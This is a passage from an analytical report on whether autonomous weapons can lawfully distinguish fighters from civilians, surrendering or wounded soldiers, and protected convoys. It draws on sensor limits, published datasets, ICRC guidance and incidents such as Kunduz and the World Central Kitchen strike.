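Civilians also have no common feature that a camera could detect, because Additional Protocol I defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to the armed forces. Soldiers in uniform do have one, but it doesn't settle whether an attacker may shoot them. A soldier gains protection by surrendering or by being too badly hurt to defend himself, and a civilian loses it while taking a direct part in the fighting. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) warns that a person can go from being a lawful target to being protected within seconds.

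### What sensors supply

| What the sensor detects | What the software would have to infer | How the inference can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Someone lying down is aiming a weapon | People also lie down to hide or sleep, or because they are wounded |
| Heat | A living person is there | Fighters and civilians are equally warm |
| Clothing | The person belongs to an army | Civilians wear army surplus, some fighters wear jeans, and thermal cameras don't record colour |
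| A carried object | It is a weapon, and the carrier is a fighter | Tools and tripods look similar, and some civilians own guns |
| Movement | Someone running between walls is attacking | Civilians under fire do the same |
| A phone signal | A known fighter is holding the phone | People lend, sell and swap phones |

A phone is the closest thing to a transponder that a person carries, because it regularly sends identifying numbers to the network. But those numbers identify the handset and the SIM card, not the person carrying them. In 2014 a former American drone operator told The Intercept that some Taliban leaders, who knew that the United States was tracking SIM cards, had handed out the cards at random among their men. A position estimated from phone masts can also be wrong by hundreds of metres.

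Software can combine phone data with other records to estimate who is a fighter. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported that an Israeli program called Lavender had scored most people in Gaza this way and marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. Unnamed intelligence officers told the magazine that a sample check had found about one in ten wrongly marked. At that rate, as many as 3,700 people on the list would have been marked by mistake. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because people approved the attacks, but any autonomous weapon that used such a list would inherit its errors.

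### A long object in a thermal image

Suppose a drone 3 km away points its thermal camera down at someone carrying a long object along a track at night. If each pixel covers 6 cm, the person's shoulders span about eight pixels. A rifle 90 cm long and 6 cm wide shows up as a streak 15 pixels long and one pixel wide, and a spade or a folded tripod looks much the same. By the pixel rule for cameras, the drone would have to come within about 400 metres for the object to be recognisable.

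The object also has to be warmer or cooler than its background to show up in a thermal image. *DEF-YOLO* (2025), a study of weapons hidden under clothing, found that a weapon shows more clearly the more its temperature differs from the body's. A rifle and a spade that have both been outdoors all evening will be at about air temperature. A hot barrel would be useful evidence that an object is a rifle, but most rifles in a war zone have not been fired recently enough to have one.

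All of these people could produce the image:

| Person | Object | Lawful target? |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy soldier on patrol | Rifle | Yes |
| Civilian taking a mortar to a firing position | Mortar tube | Yes, while doing so |
| Enemy soldier walking over to surrender | White flag on a pole | No, if the intention is clear |
| Wounded enemy soldier | Rifle used as a crutch | No, if he can't defend himself and isn't fighting |
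| Army medic | Folded stretcher | No |
| Herder guarding animals | Rifle | No |
| Farmer | Spade | No |
| Journalist | Camera tripod | No |
| One of the attacker's own soldiers | Rifle | No |

A sharper picture would distinguish a rifle from a spade, a stretcher or a tripod, but it would not show which of the people carrying rifles are protected from attack. Suppose software recognises rifles perfectly, and 40 people carrying rifles pass the drone: 25 soldiers who are fit to fight, ten herders and village guards, and five soldiers who are surrendering or incapacitated. A weapon that fired at everyone carrying a rifle would attack 15 protected people, even though the software had identified every object correctly.

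People also mistake harmless objects for weapons. In July 2007 the crew of an American Apache helicopter over Baghdad mistook a Reuters photographer's camera and long lens for a rocket launcher, and killed him, a colleague and several other people. The US Army's inquiry found that some men in the group were armed, and their weapons probably made the crew more likely to mistake the lens for another.

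### When a civilian joins the fighting

Civilians are lawful targets only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". In guidance published in 2009, the ICRC proposed that an act must meet all three of the following tests to count as direct participation. The act must be likely to harm one side's military operations, or to kill or injure people, or destroy objects, that the law protects. It must cause that harm directly. It must also be done in support of one side against the other.

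A camera can sometimes supply evidence for the first two tests, but the third usually depends on purpose. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The theft would look the same on video whatever his purpose. He is still protected from attack if he means to sell the weapons for himself, but he is a lawful target during the theft if he is taking them for the enemy.

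The time limit also makes identification harder. Under the 2009 guidance, a villager who lays a mine for one side is a lawful target on the way there, while laying it and on the way back, but not at home the next morning. Members of an armed group whose regular job is to fight remain targets throughout, even when asleep. The United States defines that group more broadly than the ICRC does. On either view, an attacker needs to know what someone has been doing for days or months, and a weapon whose sensors have tracked the person for only a minute does not have that record.

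### Surrender and wounds

Article 41 of the Protocol forbids attacks on anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who is unconscious or too badly wounded or sick to defend himself, provided he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article in the Texas National Security Review that defends autonomous weapons, stresses the word "clearly". The attacker need not guess whether a soldier secretly wants to surrender, because the soldier has to show it, for example by laying down his weapon and raising his hands, which also leaves him unable to fight.

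That makes the task easier for software, but there is no single agreed signal of surrender. According to the ICRC, Belgium, Cameroon and France take a white flag as surrender, while Canada, Côte d'Ivoire and the United States take it as a wish to talk. A thermal camera also couldn't show that the flag was white. The ICRC warns that a soldier putting down a rifle and raising his hands can produce sensor data much like that of a soldier about to raise a rifle to his shoulder.

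People have managed to surrender to drones. In 1991 Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island, off Kuwait, signalled their surrender to an unarmed drone that was spotting for an American battleship's guns. In May 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut used gestures to plead with the operators of a Ukrainian drone. They dropped him a note with instructions, and he followed the drone to Ukrainian lines. In both cases a person was watching the video, and near Bakhmut the operators could also reply. According to leaked US Army logs, an Apache helicopter crew in Iraq reported in February 2007 that two men were trying to surrender. The crew killed them after a military lawyer advised that they could not surrender to an aircraft, although Article 41 contains no such exception.

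Being wounded does not protect a soldier who keeps fighting. *Bombs, Bots* argues from this that a helicopter crew, who can't hear a soldier's screams or look closely at him in a trench, have less reason than infantry standing over him to recognise that he is out of action. The law judges both on the information reasonably available to them at the time. But a helpless soldier may not look helpless. The ICRC describes wounded people lying unconscious, gesturing incoherently from pain, or moving towards the enemy's lines to get medical care. The last of these would look like an attack in a few seconds of silent video.

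Timing matters as much as recognition. An attack drone flying at 25 metres per second takes eight seconds to cover the last 200 metres, and a soldier can drop his rifle and raise his arms in two seconds. If the software classifies him once, at 200 metres, and then only tracks the same pixels, the drone could hit a man who surrendered six seconds earlier. To prevent this, the software would have to keep checking until the drone can no longer turn away.

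### What public tests have measured

Published research is mostly about finding people rather than working out their status. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) surveys the public datasets of aerial images. Some suit narrow tasks, such as finding swimmers for sea rescue. UAV-Human, a well-known dataset that includes thermal images, was filmed from heights of only 2 to 8 metres. A person at 8 metres fills far more of the picture than one at 3 km, so results on UAV-Human are weak evidence of how an armed drone would perform at its usual working distance.

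In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) trained and tested a small, fast detection network on four altered versions of a set of 1,700 drone images. The set had seven classes of object: soldiers, tanks, artillery, missiles, radars, rocket launchers and vehicles.

| Version of the images | Share of real objects found | Share of detections that were correct |
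|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 67% | 73% |
| Simulated night vision | 66% | 71% |
| Simulated thermal | 62% | 75% |
| Light fog and blur | 56% | 62% |

For every 100 real objects in the simulated thermal images, the network found 62 and made about 21 wrong detections. These figures are averages over all seven classes, and Shuvo and colleagues give no distances. The images are ordinary photographs turned grey and recoloured, so bright things look hot. A white wall in winter would look hot and a person in a dark coat would look cold, the reverse of what a real thermal camera would record.

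The bigger gap is that the dataset has a class for soldiers but none for civilians, so the test cannot measure how often the network mistakes a civilian for a soldier. The network may well label a farmer "soldier", since that is its only class for people.

*DEF-YOLO* describes a new set of 6,000 thermal images of 22 people carrying concealed weapons. An earlier set had 600 images, of which 380 showed one of 11 people with a pistol. Both sets are for surveillance, and neither helps determine whether a long object seen from far above is a rifle, as the worked example requires.

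The closest thing to a public test of recognising the wounded comes from a project meant to save them. In *ATRACT*, Ahmad, Pina and colleagues (2026) used a small drone to film healthy British cadets acting out six movements. Four represented injury (an injured arm, an injured head, limping, and walking then collapsing) and two represented no injury (crawling and running). The cadets wore chest sensors that recorded heart rate, breathing, posture and movement. Software tracked each cadet through the video, and a neural network combined the images with the sensor readings to identify the movement. For three of the injuries, the researchers altered the healthy readings to resemble those of intensive-care patients.

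The network was right 71.4 per cent of the time from video alone and 85.7 per cent with the sensors. Those figures are five-sevenths and six-sevenths, and nearly every other accuracy in the study is also a multiple of one-seventh, so the test may have had as few as seven clips. If it did, six correct answers out of seven would be consistent with a true accuracy from about 42 to over 99 per cent. The only kind of error the network made was confusing an injured arm with a collapse.

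Ahmad and colleagues say the system is currently limited for battlefield use and intend it to advise medics, with a person making the decision. The better score is irrelevant for a weapon, because an enemy soldier will not be wearing the attacker's chest sensor. The labels would also be dangerous in a weapon, because crawling is labelled "unhurt" in this dataset and many people crawl after being shot in the leg.

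There seem to be no published tests of recognising surrender from the air or of telling armed fighters from armed civilians, though armies may have run such tests in secret. *Bombs, Bots* maintains that machines can already recognise uniforms and raised hands reliably, and that some existing weapons do. South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun, from 2006, could reportedly recognise raised arms as surrender. But listing this feature in a product description doesn't show how often it fails, and a soldier with a broken arm can't raise both arms.

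### Trackers for one's own soldiers

Armies can at least mark their own people. The US Army's Blue Force Tracker, used widely in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, sends a vehicle's GPS position to a shared map. Early versions updated the position only every few minutes. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 450 metres in five minutes, so a weapon using such a map has to keep clear of everywhere the person could have reached since the last report. As with aircraft, a missing signal doesn't show that someone is an enemy, since civilians have no tracker and a soldier's battery can run out.

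Soldiers also carry flashing lights that are visible only through night-vision equipment. On 9 June 2014, in Zabul province in Afghanistan, American soldiers were wearing working lights of this kind when a B-1 bomber's crew looked for friendly troops through the aircraft's targeting camera and saw none. The camera could not detect the lights' type of infrared, and neither the crew nor the controller on the ground understood this. The aircraft's bombs killed five Americans and an Afghan soldier. An autonomous weapon would have made the same mistake unless somebody had checked beforehand that its sensors could detect the lights.

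### Emblems that a machine can read

The red cross, red crescent and red crystal have the same weakness. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) points out that a painted emblem shows up only in visible light. Many armies use the same type of armoured vehicle for fighting and as an ambulance, and a small red cross may be the only difference between the two.

An emblem may do little to protect a vehicle from the SMArt 155, a German artillery shell that searches an area about 150 metres in radius for vehicles and attacks them without human approval. The shell checks an object's shape, material and temperature, and two of the three have to match its target profile. An armoured ambulance built on a troop carrier could match all three, and painting an emblem on it would not change any of them much.

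Hinck and colleagues propose an emblem that works across several frequencies. It would combine markings that sensors can detect with active signals, and software would be trained to recognise both. The physics is fairly simple. A cross of bare metal foil on a vehicle's painted roof stands out in a thermal image even when the foil and paint are at the same temperature, because foil emits much less infrared than paint and reflects the cold sky. Metal corners that send a radar pulse straight back could mark the vehicle for radar, and a radio beacon would reach further still.

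A beacon is also easy to copy, and an army could put one on an ammunition truck. The researchers therefore consider encryption and authentication, which would let a receiver check who issued the signal. Like signed transponder messages, these would prevent forgery but would not stop an army from moving a genuine beacon to the wrong vehicle.

The "digital emblem" now under development has a different purpose, which is to mark hospitals and similar organisations for protection against cyberattacks. Someone about to break into a server could check whether it belonged to a hospital. The Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026) reports that the ICRC began the project's second phase in Geneva on 9 July 2026.

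The standards for digital emblems are at an early stage. Linker, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026) listed the requirements in *Digital Emblems*, a draft dated 6 June for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. An IETF group is to design a general system, but it will not create emblems that have no physical counterpart, according to the IETF's *Reply to LS on initiation of two new work items*. The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, plans to publish a report titled *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems* in January 2028.

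None of this would stop a drone today. The work could still be useful for weapons later, because it covers who may issue an emblem and how a stranger can check it. An earlier design by Linker and a colleague in Zurich also lets an attacker check an emblem without revealing that he is looking. Otherwise, checking would warn the other side of an attack, and few armies would do it.

### Notified convoys and hospitals

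Aid organisations also protect themselves by telling armies where they are. They give a liaison office the positions of hospitals and warehouses, and the route, time and vehicles of each convoy, and the office passes these on to military units. Like a flight plan, this can fail if the information doesn't reach whoever is about to fire.

Médecins Sans Frontières had given American forces the coordinates of its hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, before an American gunship attacked it on 3 October 2015, killing 42 people. The US military's inquiry found that the aircraft had taken off early, without loading the list of protected sites. Just before firing, the crew sent the coordinates of their target to headquarters, which had the list, but nobody there noticed that they matched the hospital's.

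On the night of 1 April 2024, Israeli drones hit three cars belonging to the charity World Central Kitchen in Gaza, killing seven aid workers. The charity had agreed the convoy's movements with the Israeli military. The cars had escorted food trucks to a warehouse and were driving away. According to the military's inquiry, drone operators had seen a gunman on top of one of the trucks, and an officer assumed there were gunmen in the cars. The operators thought they saw someone get into a car with a rifle, but it was probably a bag.

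The charity's logo was on the cars' roofs, but the drone's camera could not pick it up in the dark. The people controlling the strike had not received details of the agreed plan. They hit the cars one after another over about four minutes, and survivors of the first explosion had moved to another car before the next. The military called the strike a grave mistake that broke its own procedures, dismissed two officers and reprimanded three commanders. A review for the Australian government by Mark Binskin, a former head of Australia's armed forces, also found serious failures but no evidence that the military had knowingly attacked aid workers.

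Almost every problem in this section occurred in those few minutes. A poor image showed a long object, the emblem did not show in the part of the spectrum the camera was using, and the notification stopped partway down the chain. A launcher that checked the notification database directly, and was blocked from firing at vehicles on an agreed route at the agreed time, would very likely have prevented the strikes. A gunman on an aid truck may be a guard, and even a fighter on the truck would not have made the people in the cars targets.

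Fighters would still abuse the rule, since they could travel with a notified convoy or copy its vehicles. As with a civilian transponder signal, a commander with better evidence would need a way to override the lock, and the override should require a second person to check the notification.

Notification also exposes people to an enemy who wants to hurt them. Hinck and colleagues cite the hospital at Al-Atareb in Syria, which was attacked even though its position had been shared. In 2020 a United Nations inquiry found it highly probable that the Syrian government or its allies had struck other sites on the UN's list of places to avoid. Ukrainian medics have told reporters that they leave the red cross off their vehicles because it draws fire.

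Encoding the list of protected sites would not keep their locations secret. Even if an army could use the file only to check whether a given location was protected, a computer could quickly check all of Gaza and map the results. The territory covers about 365 square kilometres, or 36,500 squares with 100-metre sides. Notifying an army of hospital locations helps if it wants to avoid hitting them by mistake but increases the danger if it wants to attack them, so aid workers have to judge the army's intentions.

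### Should autonomous weapons be allowed to target people?

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people directly. It would still allow weapons that attack equipment, but only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and missiles. These weapons could not attack a truck that soldiers have borrowed, because refugees may be driving it, or one like it, an hour later.

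The ICRC's legal argument is that whoever switches the weapon on must be satisfied at that moment that every strike it might make will be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as it stays active. An hour later, a tank will still be a tank, but a soldier may have surrendered or been shot, and the person who activated the weapon will not know. If an army used many such weapons and none could recognise surrender, the ICRC thinks this could amount to denying quarter, which means fighting so as to leave no survivors. It also expects the weapons to spread to police forces and criminals.

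*Bombs, Bots* replies that the law mainly regulates how armies use weapons. Where soldiers wear uniforms and no civilians are present, software would only have to recognise a uniform about as well as a soldier could. The article accepts that wars against fighters without uniforms are harder. It also relies on the point about available information, arguing that gunners shelling a trench can't tell who in it is already wounded, and that this does not make artillery illegal.

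The comparison with artillery is the strongest part of this case, but it works less well for a weapon with a camera. Gunners choose a position and never observe the people they fire at. A drone that picks out one man from 50 metres away has recorded much more about him than gunners could, so a standard based on available information should be stricter for the drone. The article concedes that an attacker must either be able to recognise incapacitated people or hold fire unless the enemy is clearly not incapacitated, but nobody has publicly shown that software can do either.

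A closed border zone is the best setting for a well-limited weapon, because no civilian is supposed to be there. South Korea developed its sentry gun for such a zone, the strip of land between it and North Korea. But in August 2024 a North Korean soldier walked across that border to defect. The gun must not shoot someone like him, even though he is in enemy uniform and heading towards it. As far as is known, a human operator has to authorise the gun to fire.

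The two camps disagree less about targeting equipment. An analyst at CEPA, a Washington research institute, argued around the end of 2023 that autonomous attacks would probably be limited to specific kinds of target with good training data, and that this weakens the case for an outright ban. But his main examples were air defences and other aircraft, and the ICRC would also permit autonomous attacks on most of these. American policy also treats equipment and people differently, since its exemption from senior review for defensive weapons excludes those that target people.

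Neither side describes autonomous attacks on people as normal practice yet. A UN panel suggested in 2021 that Turkish Kargu-2 drones might have attacked fighters in Libya autonomously, but CEPA notes that the panel produced no evidence, and the manufacturer maintains that an operator has to approve each attack. According to the ICRC, armies now use autonomous weapons almost entirely against objects. It considers this the best time for a ban, and cites the prohibition of blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely. Opponents could answer that a ban now would come when least is known about how well the weapons would work.

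Governments have not accepted a ban on targeting people. In August 2026 the ICRC complained that the draft elements for a treaty contained no such ban and no longer restricted targets to military objectives by nature. It proposed outlawing weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording close to that of the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. Løvold recounts that one draft at the November conference would have had a new protocol mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only "where necessary". A ban on targeting people would be a new rule, so its supporters would have to persuade every government that it was necessary.

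A government that believes its weapon can respect surrender could publish a test. By the rule of three used for aircraft, showing that the weapon misses fewer than one surrender in 100 would take about 300 independent trials without a miss. The trials would have to include darkness, smoke, people with one usable arm, and people who surrender only when the drone is two seconds away. Until someone does this, a person should decide on each attack against people and should be able to call it off while the weapon can still turn away.
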